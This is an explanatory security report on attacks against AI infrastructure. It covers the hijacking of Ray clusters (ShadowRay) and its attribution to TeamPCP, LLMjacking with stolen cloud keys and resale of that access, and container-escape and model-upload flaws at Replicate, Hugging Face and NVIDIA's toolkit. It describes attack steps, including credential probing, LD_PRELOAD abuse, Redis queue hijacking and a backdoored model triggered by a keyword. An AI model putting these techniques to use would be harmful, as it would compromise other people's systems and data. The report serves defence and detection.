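Keeping Ray on a trusted network has proved less safe than Anyscale's argument requires. Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let a malicious web page send commands to a copy of Ray on a visitor's laptop, even if no outsider could connect to the laptop directly. Anyscale fixed it in November 2025. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) reports that on 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws under active attack and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

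### From one open dashboard to a whole cluster

Attackers were using open Ray dashboards before the flaw was assigned a CVE number. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals among the sectors hit. Oligo Security discovered the campaign and found that intruders had controlled some machines for at least seven months. Besides providing computing power, the machines held database passwords and access tokens for companies' Stripe payment accounts and Slack workspaces.

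Lumelsky and Elbaz discovered the second campaign in early November 2025, though it may have begun in September 2024. To find victims, the attackers sent a tiny job to addresses all over the internet, telling each machine to contact a web address they were monitoring. Contact proved that a machine would run a stranger's code, so the attackers could list usable clusters without examining each one.

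Further jobs counted the machine's processors, checked for administrator rights and searched for AWS credentials. One script printed "VERY GOOD BOY" if the machine had at least eight processors and full rights. When a job failed, Ray's dashboard showed the attackers the error message, as it would any user, and they corrected the script and tried again. The scripts were full of explanatory comments and pointless status messages, which Lumelsky and Elbaz take as a sign that a language model wrote them.

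The attackers needed only a few lines of ordinary Ray code to spread through a cluster. Ray lets a programmer assign a task to a particular machine, so they listed every working machine in the cluster and assigned a copy of their script to each. Lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same organisation, usually requires stolen passwords or more software flaws. The attackers also used captured clusters to look for open dashboards elsewhere, which made the campaign a worm, an attack that spreads from victim to victim.

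The attackers used the clusters mainly to mine cryptocurrency. They installed XMRig, a mining program also used in attacks on Ollama decoys. They also shut down any miners that rival gangs had left on the same machines and blocked the rivals' mining services. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

Besides mining cryptocurrency, the attackers took credentials that gave full control of a company's working database, and used some clusters to flood other people's servers with traffic. One server gave them access to a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and training data. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't claim that the attackers copied these files, but they describe nothing that would have prevented it.

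Captured machines fetched the latest version of the attackers' script every 15 minutes from GitLab, a website where programmers store and share code. Deleting the miner achieved little while these scheduled downloads continued. But the scripts all came from one account, so defenders could stop the downloads by getting it removed, and GitLab removed it on 5 November after a report from Oligo. Five days later the attackers were using GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they had a new account within two hours. Each takedown cut off the scripts but left the dashboards open, so the attackers could submit the same jobs with a new download address.

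### What the owners could have seen

The attackers tried to leave owners enough computing power to avoid complaints. Their script counted the processors in the cluster and requested 60% of them. Ray uses the request to place jobs but doesn't enforce it as a limit, so the mining machines could still run at full load. On the thousand-machine cluster, about 60% of the machines ran at 100%. The rest remained available for the owner's jobs, which would have run more slowly or waited longer, as they do on any busy cluster.

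**The bill** might not have changed. Sixty per cent of a $3 million cluster is worth about $5,000 a day, but if the owner rented a fixed number of machines, the mining would have added nothing to the charge. Many Ray clusters automatically rent more machines when jobs are waiting and give back idle ones. The miners fitted inside the existing cluster, so their own request would not have made it grow. But they would have left less room for the owner's jobs, and Ray might then have rented more machines to run them. In that case, the owner would see the bill rise gradually and could easily put it down to having more work.

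Ray's dashboard was misleading about the most expensive equipment, the graphics processors. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a miner that had taken over graphics processors while the dashboard showed their use as 0%. The miner ran as a separate program started from inside a Ray job, and Ray's gauge did not count its use. The miner's activity coincided with 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory in use, but that alone would not alarm an experienced operator, since a model that is loaded but idle also fills memory. Measuring the processor's load with the manufacturer's own tool, outside Ray, would have been a better check.

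The same dashboard also contained the plainest evidence of the break-in, a job history that listed the intruders' jobs, including the commands that gave them remote control. On a cluster where three people submit a few training runs a week, anyone who looked would notice an unfamiliar job. A company that submits thousands of automated jobs a day would need software to compare each one with the jobs it expects.

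The attackers used false names to disguise their programs in the process list, the operating system's record of running programs. They called one miner `dns-filter`, which sounds like a network tool, and another `.python3.6`, after the language most Ray programs use. They named some of their scripts after a routine worker of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. But these names only fool someone who reads the short version of the list. The full version includes the command that started each program, and for `dns-filter` that command contained the address of a mining service.

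The attackers knew this and used the same method to find their rivals' miners. Their script searched the full commands for the names of mining programs and killed any that weren't their own. It also looked for processes using more than 25% of a processor. An owner could have run a similar search, though on a training cluster the processor test would also flag the company's own work.

**Outbound traffic** was partly disguised because the miners sent their results over an encrypted connection to port 443, which ordinary secure websites use. A record of ports and volumes would have looked normal, but a record of the domain names that the machines looked up would probably have revealed the miners, because a training cluster has no reason to contact a mining service. The 96 daily visits to GitLab would be harder to spot at a software company.

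Other connections were much easier to notice. The intruders controlled machines through reverse shells, in which the compromised machine opens a connection to the attacker and accepts typed commands over it. Several of these connections went to unusual ports, and one stayed open for 22 hours. The compromised machines also sent requests to strangers' Ray dashboards to find new victims. A firewall that allowed outgoing connections only to a short list of approved addresses would have blocked most of this traffic, and one that blocked incoming connections to the dashboard would have prevented the break-in.

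The cloud hosts had only partial information, because cryptocurrency mining and AI training both keep processors busy and hosts are not normally entitled to read a customer's job history.

In the published accounts, an outsider, Oligo, noticed the campaign, rather than any of the affected companies. Its researchers started looking again after seeing Ray in the systems of some customers, none of whom were affected. The best evidence of the delay is one victim's process list, which shows two of the attackers' remote-control programs still running on 2 November 2025, 42 and 37 days after they started on 21 and 26 September. All the reverse shells on one victim's machine ended at the same moment that day. The owner may have shut the machine down, but a restart or the attackers themselves could also have ended them.

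Checking whether a cluster was exposed was easier than finding the miners. After the first campaign, Anyscale published a free tool that lets deployers test whether their cluster accepts connections from the internet.

### How many clusters were really open

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The figure is doubtful. Elsewhere in the article they give over 200,000 and call it a tenfold increase, which would make the starting point about 20,000 rather than a few thousand. Their charts come from Shodan, and they acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots but don't estimate how many.

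The only other scan of Ray appears to be in Censys' *March 28, 2024* (2024), which found 315 exposed hosts worldwide when Oligo was reporting thousands. Incomplete scanning is unlikely to explain the difference. Durumeric et al. (2025) estimate that Censys detects 62% of services across all ports, which would imply about 500 exposed Ray hosts, and that it finds at least a third more live services than its competitors. They are assessing their own scanner, and its coverage of Ray's port could be worse than average, but it would have to be far worse for 315 detections to represent several thousand hosts.

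Exposure could have grown a great deal in the 20 months between the two reports, but 230,000 Ray servers would equal almost three quarters of the earlier survey's total for 15 programs that run language models. Decoys also can't explain the whole gap unless they were far more common among Ray servers than among Ollama servers, where they made up about half of Censys's raw count. Halving Oligo's figure still leaves 115,000 servers, 365 times what Censys found.

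A total in the thousands is therefore more plausible than one in the hundreds of thousands, but no available scan establishes which is right. The number of servers is also a poor measure of stolen computing power, because a single open dashboard can control a thousand machines.

### The link to TeamPCP

In November 2025, Oligo knew the attackers only by an account name, IronErn440. Nine months later, *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2026) identified them as TeamPCP. This criminal group had since become notorious for planting malicious code in open-source software, including the LiteLLM gateway.

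GitLab's login records link the IronErn440 account to the break-ins. From 15 October to 2 November, one internet address received reverse shells from a captured Ray cluster. Somebody logged in to the GitLab account from that address between 2 and 4 November, and on 16 November the address was receiving reverse shells from a second victim. This timing makes it unlikely that two unrelated groups shared the address.

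The connection to TeamPCP rests largely on the domain masscan.cloud. A compromised Ray cluster downloaded a script from it on 26 July 2025, five months before the group became known. TeamPCP's GitHub account later listed the domain as its official website. Lumelsky said the group was "not even trying to hide their identity" in CyberScoop's *Open-source software’s archenemy TeamPCP goes back further than anyone thought*.

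Oligo also traces the group back to 2020, through attacks on Redis databases and other exposed services that defenders had labeled TA-NATALSTATUS. This argument is weaker because much of it depends on matching folder and script names, which criminals can copy from one another. However, the earlier attackers also used masscan.cloud as a backup. Lumelsky and Elbaz accept that they can't tell whether the group changed its name, shares members with the earlier attackers, or worked closely with them.

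TeamPCP may not have fixed members. Google analyst Austin Larsen told Krebs that it is "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" with one central figure (*Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, 2026). Attributing the Ray campaign to TeamPCP therefore doesn't identify the people who carried it out.

The group's methods changed quickly once it had a public name. Around Christmas 2025 it attacked exposed web applications and Docker servers with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. By March 2026 it was breaking into open-source projects and using stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of their software. That month it also gave one of its programs code to erase machines set to Iran's time zone, although Oligo couldn't establish whether the code ever ran. In May, after the source code of its worm Shai-Hulud appeared online, the group offered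 $1,000 to whoever used the worm to compromise the most popular software. It saw the contest as a way to find recruits and buy access to more victims.

On 26 August 2026, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with 14 offences between them. Police consider both "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Private researchers had traced one of them through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain chaos*). Police estimate that the hackers compromised more than 1,000 organisations and stole at least 300 gigabytes of data (CERT-EU, 2026, *Cyber Brief (August 2026)*). The police statement describes a syndicate that created malicious open-source software, so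 a trial might never test Oligo's claim about the Ray clusters.

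## Stolen cloud credentials and the resale of model access

A criminal who hijacks a Ray cluster can use only the computing power that cluster has. Stolen cloud credentials can give access to much more, because the cloud provider will run its most expensive models for anyone with a valid key and bill the account's owner. In this section, the owner is the deployer that holds the account.

### The first documented case

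Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for an attack that began on an ordinary web server. The server ran an old version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, with a publicly known flaw (Brucato, 2024, *LLMjacking*). The intruders used the flaw to get in and copied the cloud credentials they found there.

The thieves then had to find out what the credentials could access without attracting attention. Their script could check credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, without sending a real question to any of them. On Bedrock, it requested a reply with a maximum length of minus one token. Bedrock always rejects such a request, but it returns "access denied" if the caller may not use the model and an error about the invalid number otherwise. The thieves could therefore identify a working account without the model generating any text.

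The attackers also checked whether the account kept a prompt log. Some of their requests contained the name of OAI Reverse Proxy, a free program that pools many model accounts behind one address, and Brucato took this as a sign that they meant to sell access. According to its documentation, the program will not use any AWS key with prompt logging switched on, for the sake of "privacy", so keeping a prompt log also deterred misuse.

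That deterrent weakened within four months. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes intruders who deleted the prompt-log settings instead of looking for another victim. They also switched on models that the owner had never used, whereas the first thieves had used only what was already available.

Some thieves never checked whether their prompts were being logged, so Sysdig could read them. About 95% of the prompts were role-play. One user was a student at a Russian university, working on a degree project about a chatbot for timetables and grades. Amazon restricts its services in Russia, so the student probably had no legal way to buy the same access.

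### What a stolen account can cost in a day

Brucato's worst-case estimate of the damage, $46,080 a day, is based on Claude 2, an Anthropic model of that time. Bedrock let a customer process 500,000 tokens a minute in each region (a group of data centres), and Brucato assumed a thief would use the full quota in four regions around the clock. That is 500,000 × 1,440 minutes × 4, or 2.88 billion tokens a day. A million tokens cost $8 as input and $24 as output. Brucato used the midpoint, $16, which gives 2,880 × $16 = $46,080.

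The midpoint is probably too high for chat. A chat program resends the earlier conversation with every new message, so input tokens usually far outnumber output tokens. If nine tenths of the tokens were input, the average price would fall to $9.60 and the daily cost to about $27,600.

The same calculation works for any model. At Brucato's volume, each dollar in the average price of a million tokens adds $2,880 to the daily cost. The cost reaches $100,000 a day at an average price of just under $35, or at the 2024 price with a little over twice as many tokens. As early as September 2024, Sysdig expected costs above that level when thieves used the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Investigators have since seen actual charges of that size.

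The number of requests is a poor predictor of the bill. *Urgent* (2026), a developer's plea for help on Google's forum for AI customers, reports about 1.65 million requests through one key in under two days and a charge of $4,897, or 0.3 cents per request. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), describes a case with less than a third as many requests and a bill of nearly $1 million. If those requests account for the whole bill, each cost almost $2, about 600 times as much as in the first case. At Brucato's average price, $2 buys 125,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A request can be that large when an agent, at each step, sends a large body of code or everything it has done so far.

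### The cases of 2026

The $1 million bill comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking*, a Google Cloud report published on 2 November 2026. Google Cloud's incident-response business, Mandiant, had worked on several such cases during the year, in finance, retail, technology and transport. The charges exceeded $100,000 on the worst days and added up to as much as $1 million before the owners cut off access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

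The thieves mostly got in with exposed or lost credentials. Some found model keys in public GitHub repositories. Others took over an employee's account and used it to create new access keys, which work without the second login step that protects the employee's password. A group that Google calls UNC6993 started with a misconfigured key for a service account, which is meant for software rather than people, and ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

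UNC6993 also tricked people into handing over access with a web page that posed as an application form for a group of AI users. The page sent visitors to the real website of a model service, with instructions to copy a block of text from that site into the form. The text contained an active access token, which proves that its holder has already logged in, so UNC6993 needed neither the password nor the second login step.

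The intruders often took more than model access. They searched code, databases and access logs for more credentials, and some created hidden accounts so they could return. An owner who replaces the stolen key and disputes the charges may therefore still have an intruder in the account.

*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes how fast the traffic started in a case that CrowdStrike, another security company, investigated in May 2026. The intruder had a long-term access key, but the account did not allow access to the models. The intruder used the key to obtain temporary credentials, gained higher permissions and completed the provider's sign-up steps for the models in its web console. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, about 1,700 a second, until the provider's rate limit slowed them.

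No single user works at that speed. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, and CrowdStrike concluded that many came from a reseller's customers. Tiny requests sent in between checked whether the account still worked. CrowdStrike did not give the final bill, but at the two prices per request worked out above, the burst could have cost from about $600 to almost $400,000.

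A deployer can also lose a key through the platform it uses to build and run AI applications, because these platforms often hold their customers' keys. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) list nine platforms, including Fireworks AI and Railway, that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. They added three more in the first days of November. They link the series of attacks to large-scale LLMjacking.

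### From a stolen key to a cheap subscription

The people who steal access are increasingly not the people who sell it. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Mandiant on a "division of labor" between thieves and the operators of "LLM Mixers", gateways that combine stolen keys and resell their use. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has responded to similar thefts and calls these services by the name their customers use, transfer stations. (Microsoft took legal action over a similar trade by a group it calls Storm-2139.)

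A stolen key passes through four steps. A thief first obtains it from a repository where it was left exposed, a fake form or malicious software. Thieves then test the key. According to Antipov, they now do this with a valid request for a single token of output, which costs almost nothing. Next, a reseller adds the key to a pool behind a proxy. In some of Unit 42's cases, an exposed key was in a transfer station's pool within minutes. Finally, the reseller sells access to the proxy. The keys stay hidden from customers, and when an owner cancels one, the proxy sends buyers' requests through another.

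Pillar Security documented most of such a chain in Operation Bizarre Bazaar, although the campaign used servers left open to the internet rather than stolen keys. Scanners searched for exposed model servers. Two to eight hours after a server appeared in public scan results, other machines tested it by trying common placeholder keys, listing its models and checking the quality of its replies. Pillar linked these machines to silver.inc, a website that sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. The site advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal. Its administration page displayed the message "Hiii I'm Hecker", and Pillar traced the alias "Hecker" to other services.

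Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, but these came from several groups. By late January, most of the traffic came from a separate campaign against MCP servers, which has no confirmed connection to silver.inc. Decoys also can't record sales. Pillar has good evidence that people connected with the shop were testing other people's servers, but weaker evidence of how much of the shop's supply came from those servers.

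Reselling stolen access is profitable because the seller pays almost nothing for it. Jet Night, the service behind the bill of nearly $1 million, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of leading models. At that price, covering the bill would have taken more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions. Jet Night could profit from a few hundred because heavy use raised only the victim's bill. Discounts this large would bankrupt an honest reseller, so buyers have good reason to question where the access comes from.

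According to Unit 42, many buyers are programmers who want cheap access, and others live where AI developers don't sell their models. Some may want to use a leading model's answers to train a rival. The seller can secretly substitute a worse model, read everything buyers send and use that information to rob them later. Mandiant expects criminals to favour reselling model access over cryptocurrency mining.

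### What the deployer can see, and when

The owner's most reliable sign of misuse is the bill, which arrives after the damage is done. Unit 42 explains that many providers set no limit on the tokens an account can use and charge for them at the end of a billing cycle, so a victim may not learn of the theft until the thief has used an enormous number. In some of its cases, charges approached $1 million before anyone discovered the theft.

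Small companies can lose almost as much in proportion to their size. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a user who normally spent $180 a month was charged $82,314 on 11 and 12 February after their Google key was stolen. According to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team*, the developers noticed only after the surge. They deleted their keys, switched off access to Google's Gemini models and asked for help. A Google representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials.

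That answer is harder to defend for keys that Google long told programmers were safe to place in a public web page, such as those for maps. According to PPC Land, the security company Truffle Security found that some of these keys can now also give access to Gemini, so a stranger can get in by copying a key from the page's source code. Nobody has established whether the $82,314 theft happened this way.

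A budget alert helps the owner notice a theft sooner but doesn't stop the spending. Suppose Pell Boats asks for an email when its monthly charges pass $240, and a thief starts at eleven on a Friday night. The email may arrive within hours, depending on how quickly the provider adds up usage. If nobody at Pell reads it until nine on Monday morning, the thief has had 58 hours, and at the rate of the February theft Pell would owe about $100,000. An intruder with enough rights can also switch off the alert. In one of Mandiant's cases, according to Sugue, the attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts while watching the provider's billing page, and so knew the cost of the attack before the victim did.

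Owners can detect a theft in their logs before they see the bill, if they look for the right events. Brucato published a detection rule for the invalid requests that the first thieves used to test accounts. The rule would miss today's tests, which request one token, because such a request is valid and produces no error. In 2024, attackers began using Converse, a new way of calling models on Bedrock, within 30 days of its release. The management log records these calls under a different name, so a rule written for the old calls misses them.

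A thief's attempt to hide by deleting the prompt-log settings can be a better signal than the theft itself, since an honest administrator rarely has a reason to delete them. But an alarm for such changes, like Elastic's, helps only if the owner had turned on the prompt log, because otherwise the thief has nothing to delete.

Small thefts are the hardest to find. If Pell spends $200 a month on its assistant and a thief adds $20, the increase is smaller than the normal variation between wet and dry weeks. Shivam lists the usual warning signs as unfamiliar models or regions, odd hours and a sudden rise in volume. A patient thief could avoid these by keeping the volume low and using the model Pell already uses, in Pell's region, during the working day.

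A reseller who took this little from each account would need 50,000 accounts like Pell's to supply $1 million of use a month. This may be why the known thefts are so large. But somebody noticed the theft in every known case, so small thefts could be common and go unnoticed.

### Limits, short-lived keys and alerts

Hard spending limits are the only one of the usual measures that works when nobody is available to respond. A limit can be a monthly sum or a quota of tokens per minute. If Pell needs only 5,000 tokens a minute in one region, a quota at that level lets a thief use at most 7.2 million tokens a day. At the 2024 average price, those tokens would cost $115, one four-hundredth of the cost Brucato calculated.

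A limit stops the owner as well as the thief. A low quota makes customers wait on the busiest Saturday of the summer, and if a thief uses up the month's allowance, Pell has no assistant until somebody raises the limit. Pell can take bookings by telephone for a day, but a hospital that depends on its model might prefer a large bill to an outage. A limit also fails if the thief can change it. Unit 42 has seen criminals use programmers' privileged accounts to remove limits, so the identity that calls the model should not have permission to change the account's settings.

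Short-lived credentials make a copied key less useful. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) and Unit 42 both recommend them in place of keys that last for years. A token that expires after an hour is useless by the time someone finds it in an old code repository. But it gives little protection against a fast thief, since the burst in CrowdStrike's case took two minutes. It gives even less protection if the intruder controls the server that requests new tokens or, as in that case, holds a long-term key that can create them.

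This would mostly take programmers' time. Pell would have to change its application to fetch new tokens automatically, and if the service that issues them failed, the assistant would stop too. Unit 42 also suggests accepting credentials only from the company's own network. This would block a transfer station that calls the model from its own machines, but not an intruder who sends requests through Pell's gateway. It would also block an employee working from home until someone set up a secure connection.

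**Alerts on newly enabled models or regions** take the least work of these measures for a company with simple needs. In several of Mandiant's cases, the thief switched on a model service the victim had never used, and the report advises treating any such activation as a critical security incident. Pell uses one model in one region, so it would almost never get a false alarm. A company whose programmers try a new model every week would get so many false alarms that its staff might stop reading the alerts.

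This type of alert comes earlier than a budget alert, because a thief has to enable a model before spending anything on it. Even so, the burst in CrowdStrike's case was over before any on-call engineer could have responded. Pell can avoid relying on a fast response by blocking every model and region it doesn't use. AWS offers organisation-wide rules for this, which an intruder in an ordinary account can't lift. Whenever Pell wants to try a new model or region, there will be a short delay while an administrator changes the rule. A thief could still use Pell's usual model, and only the quota would limit the spending.

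## Flaws that let one cloud customer reach another's models

Quotas and short-lived keys protect Pell Boats from people who steal its credentials, but not from another customer of the same host, who has a valid account and may be running programs on the same machine. In this section, "owners" means the host and the deployer.

### Why hosts run strangers' code

Few customers keep a graphics processor busy all day, so hosts put many customers on the same equipment. Security specialists call these customers tenants, and use "isolation" to mean the measures that keep one tenant from accessing another's programs and data.

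Most cloud hosts separate customers with containers. A container holds a program and everything it needs, isolated from the rest of the machine. Containers start quickly and waste little memory because they share the kernel of the machine's operating system. But a fault in the kernel, or in the software that sets up the containers, can let a program escape its container.

Customers also upload their own models, and a model is often partly a program. Many model files use pickle, a format of the Python language that can store instructions as well as numbers, and a computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file. Some hosts accept whole containers with the model inside. (Datasets can be dangerous too, and flaws in how Hugging Face processed them played a part in the intrusion there in July 2026.)

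### An uploaded model at Replicate

Replicate runs models that its customers upload. In January 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz told Replicate that one customer could read and change other customers' requests. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers gained this access.

The researchers built a malicious model with Cog, Replicate's tool for packing models into containers, and uploaded it. When they asked the model for an answer, it ran their commands. This gave them full rights inside their own container but no obvious way out. They noticed an open network connection belonging to a program in a neighbouring container. The two containers kept their programs separate but shared a network, so the researchers could read the neighbour's unencrypted traffic. The connection led to a Redis database holding a queue of many customers' requests, including their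 prompts.

Redis required a password, which the researchers didn't have. The neighbour had already logged in, so the researchers inserted their own commands into its open connection, and Redis accepted them. Each request in the queue could include an address to notify when the answer was ready. The researchers took one request out, replaced that address with their own server's and put the request back. Their server received the prompt and the answer, and they showed that it could also change the answer. The request they altered came from a second account of their own, and Wiz reports that no customer data was compromised.

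*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, gives Replicate's account. The neighbouring container ran a trusted program called director, which gives each model its instructions. Replicate knew that director's traffic needed encryption, but thought the containers were isolated enough that this could wait. It had missed that the containers shared a network. On 2 February, just over two weeks after Wiz's first report, Replicate removed from every model container the network privileges that the attack needed. From 20 February, it also encrypted all internal traffic from the models.

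Replicate found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the inserted commands travelled over director's own connection, so a log of who sent each command would have shown director as the sender.

### Hugging Face's inference service

Wiz's researchers had already got into Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, with the same kind of upload. According to Wiz, they copied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and changed its pickle file so that loading it gave them remote control. Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels the dangerous ones, but its inference service still ran them. The researchers later made a version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command whenever the prompt contained a secret keyword.

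The model's container ran in a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that distributes containers over many machines. From inside the container, the researchers could reach the cloud's metadata service, which gave them the identity of the machine they were on. They needed the cluster's name to use that identity in the cluster, and found it in the labels of the host's machines, which the identity also let them list. With the machine's rights, they could list all the containers in the cluster and read secrets, which proved that they could move further. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models, but doesn't report opening any.

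Wiz researchers found a second problem in Spaces, where customers host small applications. Finished applications ran in a well-isolated environment, but the environment that built them was less secure. The researchers got their own code to run there by changing one instruction in the build file. The build machine had access to a shared store of finished containers, so they could download or overwrite any container in it. An attacker could have replaced a customer's application with an altered copy, though Wiz does not describe this happening.

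Hugging Face reports that it fixed all these issues and more strictly separated the areas where models run. Wiz had recommended blocking containers from the metadata service and requiring a login for the store. Hugging Face considered banning pickle but kept it because so many researchers use it, and promotes Safetensors as a safe alternative. Protection therefore depends mostly on isolation, since a warning label may stop a careful person from downloading a malicious file but won't stop an attacker from uploading one to break into the host.

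Wiz's *SAPwned* describes a similar risk at SAP AI Core, where customers' code also ran in a shared environment. SAP fixed the flaws.

### One NVIDIA component on many hosts

Replicate and Hugging Face might have avoided their mistakes with more care, but a host can do much less about a flaw in software it has to use. AI services on all the major clouds depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to NVIDIA's graphics processors. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that gave a customer's container full control of the machine it ran on.

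When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program outside it, with administrator rights, to set up the connection. The helper inherited some of the container's settings, including `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load an extra file of code into a program. It also started in the container's folder. An attacker only had to put a file of code in the container and point `LD_PRELOAD` at it, which takes three lines of a container recipe. The helper then loaded the file and ran it as administrator. On a shared machine, the attacker could then read or alter every other customer's data and models.

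A firewall does not stop this attack, because it arrives inside a container that the host accepts and runs. Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and is fixed in 1.17.8. It also affects the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster. NVIDIA's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists Operator versions up to 25.3.0 as vulnerable, and AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists 25.3.1 as the fixed version. Wiz lists 25.3.1 as vulnerable too, probably by mistake. In an assessment included in the MITRE entry, CISA recorded no exploitation as of the day after publication.

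Wiz demonstrated this flaw on a test machine, but its researchers had used an older flaw, CVE-2024-0132, against two real hosts. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) explain in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* that the toolkit checked whether a set of folders was safe before connecting them to the container. Connecting the first folder could change where the second one led, so a container could pass the check and still gain access to the machine's whole disk.

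At Replicate, this gave the researchers the password for the central Redis database, which let them back into the queue they had reached in January 2024. At DigitalOcean, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave them access to customers' secrets, source code and models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

The same type of mistake turned up again in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the newest toolkit flaw to 1 July and rates its severity 8.5 out of 10. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed toolkit version.

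### Flaws in inference servers in 2026

An attacker who can't upload a container may still run code through the inference server. If several customers share the server, their prompts pass through the same program, so the attacker may not need to escape a container to reach them. If each customer has a separate server, the attacker gets into only one container and needs a way to escape it, such as a toolkit flaw.

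Several of the year's flaws let a model file run code even where the owner had tried to forbid it. vLLM has a setting that controls whether it may run programs supplied with a model. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22807* explains that some versions ignored this setting at start-up. The repair was incomplete, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that version 0.14.1 still ran such programs for two types of model, NemotronVL and KimiK25, even when the owner had disabled them. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes a safety check written as a Python `assert` statement. Python skips these statements in optimised mode, so anyone who turned on that mode to save a little time also disabled the check.

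Not all of these flaws involve pickle. In April, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, warned of an attack on the inference server SGLang through GGUF, another model format. A GGUF file includes a template for formatting a conversation as input for the model. SGLang processed this template in a way that allowed Python code inside it to run. CERT/CC got no reply from SGLang's maintainers.

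Other flaws need only a request over the network. On vLLM servers with a video model, a stranger could run code by sending a crafted video address, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*. GitLab lists the affected versions. On 30 July, CERT/CC disclosed six more flaws in SGLang, most of which require no login. One of them lets a stranger copy all of the model's weights if the owner has set no API key. A flaw in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, followed in November. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) traces it to an optional server that spreads a model over several machines.

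| Software and flaw | Way in | Affected versions | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22807 | Code in a model's folder | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | 0.14.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Crafted video address | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-41523 | Malicious model, in optimised mode only | Before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-15978 | Requests that make the server send out its weights | Up to 0.5.15 | None at disclosure |
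| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | Malformed request to the optional server | Builds b11450 to b12657 | b12658 |

Wiz's *CVE-2026-15978* advises SGLang users to upgrade to a patched version later than 0.5.15, but HOL, which tracks software flaws, lists no repaired version for another of the six flaws. Until a repair exists, the practical defence is to set an API key and keep the server off untrusted networks. The same goes for LMCache, an add-on that stores models' intermediate results. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in October that the LMCache flaw had no fix.

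The only case here in which customers received one another's text was caused by a fault at the host Cloudflare, not an attack. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* ("GLM-5.3 on Workers AI disclosed other people's data"; Cornelißen, 2026) describes the fault. A model keeps intermediate results about the prompt in a cache, and inference servers usually overwrite old entries instead of erasing them, because that is faster. Cloudflare offered GLM-5.3 with room for prompts of 1,048,576 tokens, but part of the system had a cache for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap and assumed that the inference server, SGLang, would reject any prompt that didn't fit. SGLang accepted them, and between 27 August and 9 September 2026 the model gave 155 answers containing text from other customers' requests.

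Hosts can save money by sharing this memory. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* explains that compressing the cache and the model lowers costs by fitting more requests onto each machine. It adds that the host must then protect the cache those requests share.

### Why a deployer would not notice

If Pell's assistant had run on Replicate in January 2024 and a criminal had found the flaw first, the criminal could have read Pell's prompts from the queue without changing Pell's bill, management log or answers. If the criminal had redirected a request, Pell might have missed a notification, which looks like an ordinary network fault. If the criminal had altered an answer, a customer could have received the wrong refund terms, and Pell would probably have blamed the model.

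The traces were on Replicate's side, where a container was inserting traffic into its neighbour's connection. At Hugging Face, the host's cloud log could have shown a machine's identity being used to list other machines, though machines in a cluster make some such calls anyway. Customers can't see either kind of record, but they can plant a trap. Pell could put a fake password in the assistant's standing instructions and set an alarm for anyone who tries it, but that would catch only an intruder who read the password and used it.

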